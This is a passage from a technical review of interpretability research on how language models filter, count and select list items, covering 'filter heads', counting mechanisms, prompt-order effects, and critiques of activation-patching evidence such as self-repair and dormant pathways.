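Tulchinskii and colleagues describe the selection as a match in meaning between query and key, which would make these heads closely related to filter heads. But a line break after an option also comes after the question, so its key could already contain a judgment of whether that option is correct. The query might then mean only "find the option marked correct". We would expect a head to have high accuracy in either case.

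Swapping queries between two questions could show whether a query contains the content of the question or only matches a mark. The swap should change which option the head selects only if the query contains that content. Gemma's score of 0.055 between question-before prompts suggests that queries for simple lists are closer to matching a mark. This could be different for harder questions, in which the model has to weigh whole sentences against each other.

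*correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that marks are not the main mechanism. One of its arguments is that a model can't always tell whether an option is right when it reads it. If a question asks which of two hands would win in rock-paper-scissors and the first option is "rock", the answer depends on the second option. Similarly, in filtering, a model can flag "Peach" as a fruit as soon as it reads it, but it can't flag "Bus" as the heaviest item until it has read the rest of the list. Eager evaluation with one flag per item is therefore possible only when the model can check the condition using the item and the text before it.

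The post's author also tested three combinations of Llama 3 models and question types, each with over 90% accuracy whether the question or the options came first, and ranked the attention heads by how much they contributed directly to the right answer. The rankings for the two prompt orders were nearly identical, and the strongest heads ranked the same in both. Since a model can't use marks on the options when the options come first, the author infers that marks are not the main mechanism when the question comes first either.

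This experiment and the planted-flag one mostly concern different stages, so their results need not conflict. A head has a large direct effect if its output goes straight into the final scores, so the ranking favours heads that write the answer over those that select it. The model could select an item in two ways and still use the same heads to turn it into a letter. The author acknowledges that both routes might share heads and that the ranking could miss indirect effects. The result does support a common final stage, which is compatible with flags determining what reaches it.

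### When the order does change the answers

These models answer object-type questions so easily that accuracy could hardly reveal a difference between lazy and eager filtering. On harder tasks, the order can greatly affect accuracy. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave 21 models of up to 9 billion parameters multiple-choice questions about a short passage. Average accuracy was 69.26% when the passage came first, followed by the question and the options, but 54.54% when the passage came last, about the same as with no passage.

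When the passage comes last, the causal mask prevents the vectors at the options from including anything from the passage, so the model has to wait until the very end of the prompt to compare the options with the evidence. Encoder models, in which every token can attend to every other token, showed almost no accuracy gap between the orders. When Ok and Lee took the options' vectors from passage-first prompts and patched them into passage-last prompts, accuracy rose by 6.0 points. This recovered about 40% of the loss, so the options' vectors explain only part of it.

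When the passage came before the options, preventing the options from attending to it reduced accuracy to 42.46%. This is lower than when the passage came after the options, so the block must do more than reproduce the effect of moving the passage. A likely reason is that a passage placed last can still attend to the options, whereas in the blocked prompt neither can attend to the other.

For "find the fruit", a model needs only one stored association to tell whether an item matches, so a comparison at the last token is enough. Working out which of four statements follows from 300 words takes more computation, and a model that can start while reading the options has an advantage. So the equal accuracy for lists doesn't mean that lazy and eager evaluation are equally good in general.

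Reading the question early can also hurt performance. Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, studied models that take both images and text. These models read an image as hundreds of tokens, and a question before the image changes the vectors at those tokens. Four of five models did worse with the question first. On the NaturalBench benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B answered every question in a related group correctly 27.0% of the time with the question first and 35.1% with it last.

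To find out where the answers came from, they prevented the last token from reading certain parts of the prompt directly. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, on 250 pairs of yes-or-no questions:

| The last token can't read | Question first | Question last |
|---|---|---|
| The question | +0.4 | −5.6 |
| The image | −9.6 | 0.0 |
| A random stretch of text | +0.4 | −0.8 |

When a model answers a question about an image, the last token depends on the image if the question comes first and on the question if it comes last. In the first case, the question has already influenced the image's vectors. This resembles list filtering, where putting the question first moves the decisive information from the query to the items. But filter heads at the last token read the list items directly, whereas a model given the image and then the question does just as well when the last token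 can't read the image. The question's tokens have presumably already collected what the model needs from it.

Abhinandan and colleagues also found that the last token attends less to the question when a long image separates them, with peak attention of 0.068 compared with 0.148. They measured this on prompts that the model got wrong only in the question-first order, so the gap may be smaller in general. Distance might be one reason the filter heads form weaker queries when a list separates the question from the answer. Stating the question both before and after the image recovered most of the lost accuracy. It would be interesting to test filter heads on such a prompt too, because it makes both kinds of processing possible. The model would have flags on the items and a second copy of the question next to the answer.

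### Mixed strategies in another task

Language models have more than one way to retrieve facts, just as they do to filter lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how models retrieve facts from texts such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea". Earlier research had suggested that a model asked about Tim works out that he is fourth and then retrieves the fourth drink or food. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also found a *lexical* mechanism, which retrieves whatever goes with the name "Tim", and a *reflexive* one, which uses a direct pointer to "tea".

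They separated the three with a patching experiment. In the source prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They copied the residual stream at the last token into the original prompt, which asks about Tim. Each mechanism then predicts a different answer:

| What the copied vector specifies | Answer in the original prompt |
|---|---|
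| The second position | jam |
| The name "Ann" | ale |
| A pointer to "pie" | pie |

In tests of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on lists of 20 pairs or triples, position almost entirely determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it explained only about 20% of the answers, and the other two mechanisms had more influence. The researchers found similar mixtures in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families.

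Because of the causal mask, word order limits which mechanisms the model can use here, as it does for match flags. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "Tim" can't include "tea", which comes later. So to answer who loves tea, the model can't search the names for one that already has "tea" attached. It needs a pointer instead, which an earlier step must retrieve.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues built a model of how the three signals add up or suppress each other, and it predicted the language models' next-token probabilities with 95% agreement. No comparable model exists for filtering. Sen Sharma and colleagues have shown that the predicate and the flag can each influence the choice, and Gemma's score of 0.412 for question-after queries in question-before prompts suggests that neither always determines it. A similar model could use the strength of the query, the strength of the flag and the item's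 place in the list to predict which item the language model will choose when they conflict.

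## Do other tasks and other operations use the same parts?

In almost every test so far, the model had to name the one item that fits. Sen Sharma and colleagues wrote six tasks in all, each of which requires filtering but asks for something different. Here is an example of each, with Llama-70B's accuracy on 1,024 such prompts:

| Task | List | Request | Answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select one | Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen | Find the fruit | Peach | 99.32% |
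| Select by letter | a. Banana, b. Paperclip, c. Oven, d. Dress, e. Church, f. Bench | Which is a clothing? | d | 98.63% |
| Select first | Church, Scarf, Pendant, Slow cooker, Temple | What is the first building? | Church | 78.42% |
| Select last | Horse, Anklet, Golf ball, Cow, Necklace | What is the last animal? | Cow | 87.01% |
| Count | Trombone, Flute, Guitar, Train, Car | How many vehicles? | Two | 67.38% |
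| Check presence | Refrigerator, Museum, Notebook, Toaster, Juicer | Is there a kitchen appliance? | Yes | 91.02% |

The question always follows the list. The experiments on the model's internals use only prompts that the model answers correctly, which excludes about a third of the counting prompts.

### Sharing heads and sharing a predicate

Two tasks could use the same filter heads even if a predicate copied from one did not work in the other, so the researchers ran two experiments. In the first, they used one task to find heads and tested those heads on another task. For example, they could find heads with "find the fruit" prompts, then copy those heads' queries between two select-last prompts. In the second, they copied queries between prompts from different tasks. If the predicate carries over, copying the queries from "find the fruit" into "How many vehicles are in this list?" should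 make the model count the fruits.

Heads found with one of the four selection tasks also worked on the other three, with causality scores of at least 0.70, except for the set found with select-by-letter prompts. The researchers suggest that picking a letter is computationally simpler than producing the item. The select-by-letter search also kept only 45 heads, compared with 79 for select one and 145 for select last, so it may have left out heads that the other tasks need.

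Sets of heads can differ substantially even when scores are high. Select last has 145 heads and select one has 79, so at least 66 of the select-last heads aren't in the select-one set. A few strong heads produce most of the effect in select one, so two sets could both work well because they share those few.

The selection heads failed on counting, but the counting heads partly worked on selection. The researchers favour the explanation that counting uses some of the selection heads plus others that add up the matches, though they haven't identified these additional heads. A search on counting prompts would then find both kinds, while a search on selection prompts would miss the heads that add up the matches. The heads for checking presence scored poorly even when both prompts came from that task.

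When the researchers moved the predicate itself between tasks, the scores were mostly a little lower but followed the same pattern. The clear exceptions were select first and select last, whose predicates transferred poorly to and from other tasks even though they transferred well within their own tasks.

The list in the select-first example contains two buildings, so "is a building" doesn't settle the answer. The query might therefore also favor early items, but simply adding that preference to the category wouldn't explain the poor transfer. In the select-last example, a necklace comes after the cow, so a query that works in its own task has to rank any animal above every other item and use order only to break ties. Such a query should also work on a list with a single animal. Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that these queries entangle the predicate with task-specific information, which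 would mean that the tasks share heads but not a representation.

According to the paper's abstract, the predicate carries over "even in tasks". On the project's website, Sen Sharma and colleagues describe "non-trivial portability for a group of similar tasks", which fits these results better.

### What happens without the heads

To find out whether the model needs the heads, the researchers switched them off by making the last token read only from the marker at the start of the text. For each task they used the heads found with that task, and they compared the result with switching off random heads:

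| Task | Heads found | Share of all heads | Accuracy without them | Accuracy without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select one | 79 | 1.5% | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Select by letter | 45 | 0.9% | 0.4% | 100% |
| Select first | 81 | 1.6% | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Select last | 145 | 2.8% | 9.22% | 99.4% |
| Count | 64 | 1.3% | 89.80% | 99.19% |
| Check presence | 21 | 0.4% | 98.61% | 99.2% |

Sen Sharma and colleagues say that the heads for each task make up less than 2% of the model's total. That is true of five tasks, but the 145 heads for select last are 2.8% of the model's 5,120. The discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion, because switching off random heads did almost no damage.

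Selection clearly depends on these heads. In three of the four selection tasks, accuracy falls below chance. Picking one of six letters at random would be right about 17% of the time, but the damaged model was right on about 2 of 512 select-by-letter prompts. It may be giving answers that aren't in the list or consistently preferring a wrong item, but accuracy alone can't distinguish between these.

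Turning off the 64 counting heads lowered the counting score by only about 9 points more than turning off random heads did. This casts some doubt on the idea that counting builds on the selection heads. If the counting heads included a filter that the count needed, turning them off should have done much more harm. Perhaps changing these heads' queries can redirect the count, but the model has other ways to get the answer when the heads are off.

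The 98.61% figure for checking presence shows only that the task can be done without the 21 heads the researchers switched off. Their search had found these heads for this task, but the heads had already scored poorly. The effect of switching off the 79 select-one heads on this task remains unknown from this result.

The search and the ablation also cover only the end of the prompt. In "How many vehicles are in this list?", several tokens come between "vehicles" and the final colon. The model could compare the items with the category at those tokens, possibly with the same heads, and pass only a number or a yes to the last token. Abhinandan and colleagues' image models seem to do something like this when the question follows the image. Switching off the 79 heads at every token after the list would show whether counting uses different parts or the same ones at earlier tokens.

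### Why a filter head cannot simply count

There is also a reason in the arithmetic of attention why counting needs something extra. In the toy head from earlier, a matching item had a score of 4.24 after scaling, and $e^{4.24}$ is about 69.6. Every other item had a score of 0. If a list of five contains $k$ vehicles, the vehicles' combined share of the attention is

$$\frac{69.6\,k}{69.6\,k + (5-k)}.$$

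This is 94.6% for one vehicle, 97.9% for two and 99.1% for three. The attention weights always sum to one, so the head returns an average of what it reads. The average of two vehicles looks much like one vehicle, so the output works for finding an item but is nearly useless for counting.

A head could get around this by also attending to a fixed token, such as the marker at the start of the text. Suppose that the marker always has the same score as a vehicle. Its own share then falls as the number of vehicles rises:

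| Vehicles among five items | Share on the vehicles, without the marker | Share on the marker, if included |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 93.3% |
| 1 | 94.6% | 48.6% |
| 2 | 97.9% | 32.9% |
| 3 | 99.1% | 24.8% |

With $k$ matches, the marker's share is roughly $1/(k+1)$, and later layers could convert that share into a count. The method becomes less reliable for larger counts, since going from 11 matches to 12 only lowers the share from about 8.3% to 7.7%. Checking whether there is any match would be easier, because the first match cuts the share almost in half.

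Nobody has shown that Llama-70B counts like this, but the example shows that one query for "is a vehicle" could serve both tasks if other parts handled the result differently. So the failure of selection heads on counting doesn't necessarily follow from how attention works.

### How models count

Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, looked for a running count in the vectors of list items. They used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and lists of up to nine fruit names. In one experiment, they overwrote $k$ items in a destination list with the vectors of items from a source list. If those vectors carry a count and the model continues from it, the answer should be

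$$N_{\text{source}} + N_{\text{destination}} - k.$$

For example, two items from a list of six could replace two items in a list of five. They would bring along a count of six, and the three remaining items would raise it to nine. These are the average probabilities that the models gave to the predicted answer when the researchers replaced the items and the commas between them:

| Items replaced | Llama 3, question first | Llama 3, question last | Qwen 2.5, question first | Qwen 2.5, question last |
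|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.23 |

With two or three items, the models usually continued from the imported count if the question came before the items, but seldom if it came after. This resembles the difference between match flags and filter heads. If the question comes first, a model can run the `reduce` step as it reads, but otherwise it seems to do something else. Sen Sharma and colleagues always put the counting question last, where the evidence for a running count is weakest.

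The models store some of the count at the commas. In question-first prompts with three items replaced, importing only the commas gave Llama 3's predicted answer a probability of 0.69, compared with 0.35 for importing only the items. In Qwen 2.5 the items mattered more (0.81 compared with 0.57). Accuracy differed in a similar way. When a list repeated a single fruit and the question came last, Hasani and colleagues found that removing the commas reduced Llama 3's accuracy from 94.44% to 19.44%, while Qwen 2.5 did slightly better without them. A filter head that reads from the items might therefore miss much of the count in Llama 3 but not in Qwen 2.5.

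Llama 3's counting is also less general than Python's `len`, which counts a list's items regardless of what they are. In mixed lists with some repeated fruit, the model gave the correct number of apples 94.35% of the time, but the correct total number of items only 6.23% of the time. Hasani and colleagues report that models can keep separate counts for different kinds of item, and that the answer often follows the highest count in the context instead of the sum. That may explain the failure, but not why the same model correctly counted lists in which every fruit was different 99.23% of the time.

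One part of the mechanism carries over to new items. The researchers calculated vectors for the difference between positions in fruit lists and applied them to a task about counting animals. This produced the predicted result 68% of the time on average, which is some evidence that `reduce` has a reusable component, like the reusable predicate for `filter`.

### When the count is there but the answer is wrong

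Other studies have traced counting errors to a late stage, after the model has represented the right number. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to count every item in lists of 3 to 15 items, with no condition to check. On 520 lists of common words, Llama-3.1-70B was right 46.5% of the time, but a linear probe could read the correct number from the model's vector at the answer position for 97.9% of the lists. Even on the lists that a model got wrong, the probes recovered the right number 85% to 96% of the time, depending on the model.

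But the model may not use the copy that the probe reads. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports interventions on six models, including Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, where Sen Sharma and colleagues found most of their evidence for filter heads. The count was readable at every depth, but the models didn't use that linear code at the point where they produced the answer. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) also attributes counting failures to routing, meaning that the information doesn't reach the output as it should.

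These results suggest that a `reduce` step can go wrong in at least two places. The model may fail to add up the matches, or it may add them up and then answer with a different number. Accuracy on "How many vehicles are in this list?" doesn't show whether the model made one of these errors or filtered the wrong items.

Combining the steps may be difficult in itself. Llama 3 had little trouble counting repeated apples in a mixed list. Llama-8B, a closely related model, correctly answered only 63.28% of Sen Sharma and colleagues' counting questions, where the matching items have different names and share only a category. The lists in the two studies also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only weak evidence. A direct test would have one model count items in the same lists with and without a category to check.

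Models also differ more in how they miscount than in how they filter. The search for filter heads worked in both Llama and Gemma. For counting, Ait Hou and colleagues found that Llama's wrong answers were too low 99% of the time, while two Qwen models and Gemma-27B often replaced an odd number with a nearby even one. Even models that make the same mistake don't necessarily make it in the same way. Reversing and halving the output of one late MLP corrected 20% to 25% of the odd-number errors in the two Qwen models, but only 5.5% in Gemma. In the larger Qwen model, the same change fixed 84 answers and broke 182.

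Counting may also need its own attention heads. *Counting Circuits* (2026), a study of models that take images and text, distinguishes heads that aggregate a count from heads that detect existence or difficulty. If text-only models have a similar division, that would help explain why counting and checking presence behaved differently from selection and from each other.

### From a selected item to an answer

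The selection tasks also need a `reduce` step, though a simpler one. In select by letter, the model has to turn "Dress" into "d". The output patching described earlier suggests that filter heads write both the item and its order ID, although earlier filter heads may also have passed on the predicate. The order ID would be enough to find the letter if later layers could use it as a reference.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found a mechanism that could do this. They gave a model short stories in which, for instance, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and asked the model what Carla believes the cup contains. The model appears to answer in two steps, which they call *lookbacks*.

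1. At the word "coffee", the model stores the order IDs of the character and the cup, together with the order ID of the drink itself. When the question comes, the last token looks for those two order IDs and retrieves "second drink".
2. The last token then uses "second drink" to find the word "coffee" and retrieves its content.

In each step, a *pointer* at the last token forms a query, and an *address* at the earlier token forms a matching key. The head then retrieves the *payload*. The payload of the first step becomes the pointer of the second.

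To test the second step, Prakash and colleagues wrote another story in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. In Llama-3-70B, they copied the vector at the final colon from this story into the original one. If the vector still held the names from the question, the answer would remain "coffee". If it held a finished answer, the answer would change to "tea". When they copied it in any layer from 34 to 52, the output was "beer", the first drink in the original story, so the vector held the drink's position. After layer 56, the answer was "tea" in all 80 cases.

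The timing is similar in filtering, where the strongest heads are in layers 29 to 42 and the model has its answer by about layer 60. So a filter head could supply the order ID and a later lookback could fetch the letter. But nobody has compared the heads involved, and the two studies used different versions of Llama-70B. The last token also differs in what it carries. In the middle layers of a filtering prompt, it carries the predicate more strongly than a position, whereas in the stories position determined the answer.

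In both mechanisms, an attention head retrieves information from the token whose key matches a query. This may be the more general operation, with the query specifying a kind of thing in filtering and a place in a lookback. However, this description is so broad that it comes close to describing attention itself.

### Is there a map?

The evidence for a `map` step is older but looser. Sen Sharma and colleagues identify it with *enrichment*, in which early layers add stored associations to the vector at a name. They credit Geva, Bastings and others (*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, 2023) and earlier work by Meng and others. Their own best evidence is that the model could still filter lists when the question came last, even after they replaced each item's vectors with ones from neutral text.

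Like `map`, the model processes every item separately. But `map` also takes a function as an argument, so a programmer can replace "attach the category" with "translate into French". In a question-last prompt, the model can't choose a function to suit the question, so it adds whatever it learned to add in training. The effect of the nationality reminder suggests that the context can influence this step, but such influence is still far from applying an arbitrary function to each item.

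The function vectors described in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and others, 2024) look more like the missing argument, although their effect depends partly on format. But in the experiments described earlier, the vector acts at the end of the prompt, where the model has one word to transform, whereas `map` would have to transform every item in a list.

One could test this with a request such as "Give the opposite of each word: hot, big, clean". The model writes its answers one at a time, so it could apply the same function vector three times, moving to the next word after each answer. This would be closer to a loop than to a parallel `map`, but it would still be a reusable transformation of every item. If one could replace the "opposite" vector with a "past tense" vector partway through, and the model then continued from the correct item, the function and the movement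 through the list would be separate parts.

### Has anyone shown the operations being combined?

Functional programming has `map`, `filter` and `reduce` so that programmers can combine them freely. Moving a predicate from a select-one prompt into a select-by-letter prompt is a limited example of this in a language model. The researcher replaces the filter, and the destination prompt's own last step still turns the chosen item into a letter. This works between similar tasks, but it doesn't work well for select first and select last, where the filter and the last step don't seem to be separable.

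The stages can also merge. In their conference slides, Sen Sharma and colleagues show map, filter and reduce as separate stages only for question-last prompts. For question-first prompts, they show the map and the flagging as one stage. A running count of apples would merge the stages further, since it checks each item and updates the total in the same pass.

The two lookbacks are stronger evidence of one step feeding another, because Prakash and colleagues changed the intermediate result and got the answer they had predicted. Both steps are retrievals, though, so the two operations are similar. None of the studies discussed here tests a filter followed by a count in this way. Such a test would have to replace the predicate and the final operation independently. If the task is "find the fruit", replacing only the predicate should produce the vehicle, replacing only the final operation should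 produce the number of fruits, and replacing both should produce the number of vehicles.

Work on other tasks gives some reason to expect reuse. Sen Sharma and colleagues say their results agree with Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick's *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2024), which found that different tasks can use common sub-circuits. They also cite Yang, Campbell and others (*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2025), who describe three stages in which early layers turn tokens into abstract variables, middle layers operate on sequences of those variables, and late layers look up the values. These stages resemble enriching the items, selecting an order ID and retrieving the answer. But many procedures would fit an outline this general, so the resemblance doesn't show that the two processes use the same heads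 or codes.

A model that has learned two operations separately may still be unable to combine them. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information in Large Language Models* (Chen, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tested this with changes to sentences, such as turning a statement into the passive or into a question. The researchers fine-tuned Llama3-8B on some pairs of changes and tested it on new pairs. A model that had learned to apply $B$ then $A$, and $C$ then $B$, should also be able to apply $C$ then $A$. It generally couldn't, though it did better when given the result of the first step. The researchers conclude that the model treated a pair of changes partly as one longer change. They trained it on a small dataset and didn't examine its heads, so the result is weak evidence about what a larger model might learn from ordinary text. Still, it shows why a correct answer to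 "How many vehicles are in this list?" doesn't establish that a model combines a general filter with a general count. The model may have learned to count members of a category as a single operation.

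## How much does a successful transfer prove?

In 442 of 512 tests, Llama-70B applied a predicate from one prompt to the list in another. To get from there to the claim that the model has a general filter, one needs five premises:

1. The causality score counts real changes of answer.
2. The predicate causes these changes, and not something else that the queries carry.
3. The model relies on the same heads when nobody interferes with it.
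4. What the heads do is filtering, and not another procedure that happens to pick the same items.
5. The procedure works for conditions of every kind.

The evidence for the first three is fairly good. The last two are much harder to defend.

### What the score counts

Sen Sharma and colleagues score only prompts that the model answers correctly. This is reasonable, because a model that can't find the vehicle may have no usable predicate to copy. This rule excludes under 1% of prompts for finding one object, but about 22% of select-first prompts and about 33% of counting prompts, and the mechanism may break down on the excluded prompts.

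The score also ignores every word outside the list. Suppose that after a patch the model gives "Cherry" a probability of 3%, "Ambulance" 2% and some unrelated word 60%. The pair counts as a success, although the model would not have answered "Cherry". In a similar experiment with two possible answers, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026, *Test, then Route*) count a change only if the two answers together have at least 30% of the probability, which excludes patches that merely disrupt the output. Under this rule, random vectors of matched size changed the answer only about 2% of the time.

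Most of the filter heads' successes would probably pass such a test. Patching raises the target's logit by 9.03 on average, and replacing the queries of 79 random heads never made the target the top-scoring item. Still, it would be easy to report how much probability stays on the items in the list.

Most of the scores come from a single random draw of 512 pairs. For objects, the usual 95% interval is

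$$0.863 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.863 \times 0.137}{512}} \approx 0.863 \pm 0.030.$$

The success rate on prompts of this kind is therefore probably between 0.83 and 0.89. This range accounts for sampling error but not for the choice of categories. Elsewhere in their paper, Sen Sharma and colleagues use 238 objects from this dataset in 16 categories. If the 512 pairs draw on the same 16, each category supplies the source predicate about 32 times, and the range may not hold for a seventeenth category. Professions give better evidence about new predicates, because the search for the heads included none. The success rate on professions was 0.836.

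Two choices in the method also raised the score. Averaging the source queries over answer positions added 7 to 10 points, and patching two tokens instead of one added about 4 for objects but nothing for professions (0.842 with one token and 0.836 with two). If the two effects add up, copying one query from one prompt at one token would score about 0.72 to 0.75 on objects, which is lower than the headline figure but still far above the zero for random heads.

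The researchers tried sparsity penalties up to 1 and kept 0.02, which gave the best transfer from multiple-choice prompts to another format, so Llama-70B's other scores across formats are not fully independent of that choice. The bias is probably small, because they tuned only one number, and Gemma-27B's predicates transferred between layouts without loss even though the researchers didn't retune the penalty for that model.

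### What else travels with the predicate

Averaging queries across prompts removes most of the order ID (the source answer's position), which is otherwise transferred along with the predicate. This is a fair test of whether the queries contain a predicate. But the model didn't form the averaged query for any single prompt, so the 0.863 result applies to a predicate with most of the positional information removed. With ordinary queries, that information seems to decide the outcome in 7 to 10 of every 100 pairs.

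The position probably comes from earlier filter heads, so what looks like a predicate in a late head could partly be the result of their search. Source prompts that ask for a fruit when the list has none help separate the two, because the early heads have no fruit to find and no position to pass on. The transfer scored 0.80 with these prompts. The researchers presumably could not average over answer positions in this test, since there was no answer to move. If so, the 0.80 should be compared with the unaveraged score of roughly 0.76 to 0.80, and removing the answer did not lower the score.

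A patch can also carry over the general context of the source prompt. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, found this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Switching off five attention heads damaged the model's answers to questions about adding and subtracting clock times. The task could be read from heads selected in this way, and restoring the leading head's normal activity in the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Despite this apparently strong evidence that the head represents the requested operation, moving its output between prompts did not transfer addition in particular. When Quirke moved the output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the source answer rose by 1.209, compared with 1.338 in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation.

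Quirke ran the full set of controls on roughly 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. None of the combinations with full controls showed clean transfer. The filter heads pass a test that other plausible-looking heads fail. That test is also hard to pass by moving general context from one prompt to another, because the model has to pick an item that never appears in the source prompt.

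A control like Quirke's would still be useful. If both prompts ask for a vehicle, copying the query should leave "Ambulance" as the answer and not raise "Cherry". When Sen Sharma and colleagues copied the whole residual stream, even a random item that fit neither predicate gained slightly in the middle layers, so part of the target's gain may be unrelated to the predicate.

### Does the model normally use this route?

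Patching shows how a vector can change the answer. Switching the heads off tests more directly whether the model depends on them. When they were switched off, accuracy on finding an object fell to 22.5%. But language models often compensate for damage, which makes the results of both kinds of experiment harder to interpret.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave factual prompts to a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They measured each layer's importance both by how much its output directly added to the logit of the model's preferred answer and by how far that logit fell when they replaced the output with one from a different prompt. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution, even though removing a layer can also disrupt the layers that depend on it. In one example, when they removed the attention output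 of layer 18, the attention in layer 20 made up part of the loss.

This is called *self-repair*. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that it also occurs when researchers remove a single head, and that it occurs on ordinary text as well as factual prompts. The paper also found that self-repair is imperfect and noisy.

Self-repair makes it risky to infer that a head is unimportant when removing it barely lowers accuracy. For example, Llama-70B counted almost as well without its counting heads, but other parts of the model may have taken over. A large drop in accuracy is easier to interpret, because it occurred despite any repair. Self-repair would also tend to make a patched predicate look weaker than it is.

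Some of this correction happens even when nobody interferes with the model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that many layers partly reverse what the previous layer added. The outputs of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The pattern appeared in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, and the correction grew with the size of the previous layer's contribution. In Llama 3.1 8B, colons were among the tokens with the most corrections, and filter heads operate at the final colon.

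A patch that changes what a filter head writes in layer 35 may also change what layer 36 removes. If so, the 3.55 points that the strongest head adds to the target's logit are a net effect that includes how the rest of the model responds to the patch.

A patch can also change the output through a dormant pathway, one that the model doesn't normally use. Quirke attributes this objection to Makelov and colleagues, who showed that replacing part of a vector can have this effect. In a simple example with two-entry vectors, the first entry is 1 for "fruit" and −1 for "vehicle", but later layers ignore it. A nonzero second entry would change the answer, but that entry is always 0 when the model runs normally. If the source is "fruit" and the destination is "vehicle", their vectors are $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$.

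Now suppose that a search settles on the diagonal direction $u = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, and a researcher copies only the component along it:

$$(-1,0) + \big[(1,0)\cdot u - (-1,0)\cdot u\big]\,u = (-1,0) + (1,1) = (0,1).$$

The second entry is now 1, although it was 0 in both prompts, and the answer changes. The researcher would conclude that the model uses direction $u$ to represent the predicate, but neither original run used $u$ to choose an answer.

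A successful patch of this kind would reveal a route the model really uses if the second entry varied with the predicate in normal runs. Telling that case apart from a misleading one requires removing the entry from normal runs and checking whether the answers get worse.

The filter-head results are less vulnerable to the problem because the main experiments copy whole queries. In the example, copying the whole vector gives $(1,0)$, so the second entry stays at 0 and nothing happens. A dormant route would also not produce the drop to 22.5%. The version that copied only selected terms of each head's query is more vulnerable, though its directions come from the model's weights rather than a free search.

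A powerful enough search can still find something that works by chance. Thavarasa and Sukumar cite Sutter and colleagues (2025) for the finding that optimised subspaces can pass patching tests even in randomly initialised models, which have learned nothing.

Thavarasa and Sukumar had trained models follow rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". They searched for a part of the residual stream that controls which answer goes with which outcome. In all three models, they found a subspace that switched between "dog" and "cat" in 100% of test cases but between "fox" and "owl" in at most 1.3%. In Gemma-3-4B, it also switched between "dog" and "cat" at least 97% of the time when the rule was in Tamil or Chinese. The subspace was tied to those two words, which stayed in English throughout, so its success across languages didn't show that it was abstract.

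The search for filter heads is much more restricted, since it can only switch whole heads on or off. But it optimises nearly the same quantity the causality score measures, and comparing the results with random heads doesn't control for this, because the random heads weren't optimised. One could run the same search with a meaningless goal, such as making a query for "fruit" select clothing and a query for "vehicle" select animals. If that search also succeeded, the original result would prove less. For now, the best reply to this concern is that heads found with objects also work for professions, and that their predicates carry over to lists of words in another script.

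### A filter or a search by similarity?

Even if the heads carry "is a fruit" and the model uses it, they might be finding the item whose meaning is closest to "fruit" rather than filtering. Search engines often represent a request and each document as vectors and return the documents whose vectors are most similar to the request's. A filter head similarly computes a dot product between a vector describing the requested property and a vector describing each item.

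In a program, `is_fruit("Peach")` is true or false whatever else is in the list, and `filter` can return three items or none. A similarity search ranks the items, so it always has a best result. A head behaves more like the search, because its attention still has to go somewhere when the list has no fruit, even if only to the marker at the start of the text.

One version of this objection is that the query represents a particular fruit and finds something like it. The source prompts that have no answer rule this out, but they don't rule out a query that represents fruit in general. Such a query might give a fairly high score to "Orchard" or "Juicer", which are related to fruit but aren't fruit. A list that has an orchard but no fruit would be a good test, because a filter would return nothing, whereas a similarity search would probably return the orchard. The closest existing task is to determine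 whether a list contains any match, and the heads scored poorly on that even within the task.

Adding two queries doesn't distinguish a filter from a search either. Sen Sharma and colleagues interpret the sum of "is a fruit" and "is a vehicle" as "fruit or vehicle". But because the dot product is linear, the sum only gives each item the total of its two separate scores. This is the same as "or" only if no item has both properties. For example, let the two entries of the toy head stand for "actor" and "politician", so that the summed query is $(2,2)$. The list contains someone who is only an actor, someone who is only a politician, someone who is both, and someone who is neither:

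| Person | Key | Attention from an ideal "or" | Attention from the summed query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | $(3,0)$ | 33.3% | 1.4% |
| Politician | $(0,3)$ | 33.3% | 1.4% |
| Both | $(3,3)$ | 33.3% | 97.2% |
| Neither | $(0,0)$ | 0% | 0.02% |

With this list, the query behaves like "actor and politician". If the third person were removed from the list, the query would divide its attention equally between the actor and the politician, like "or". In the test, every list contained exactly one item that fit either predicate, so an "or" and a sum of scores would give the same answer.

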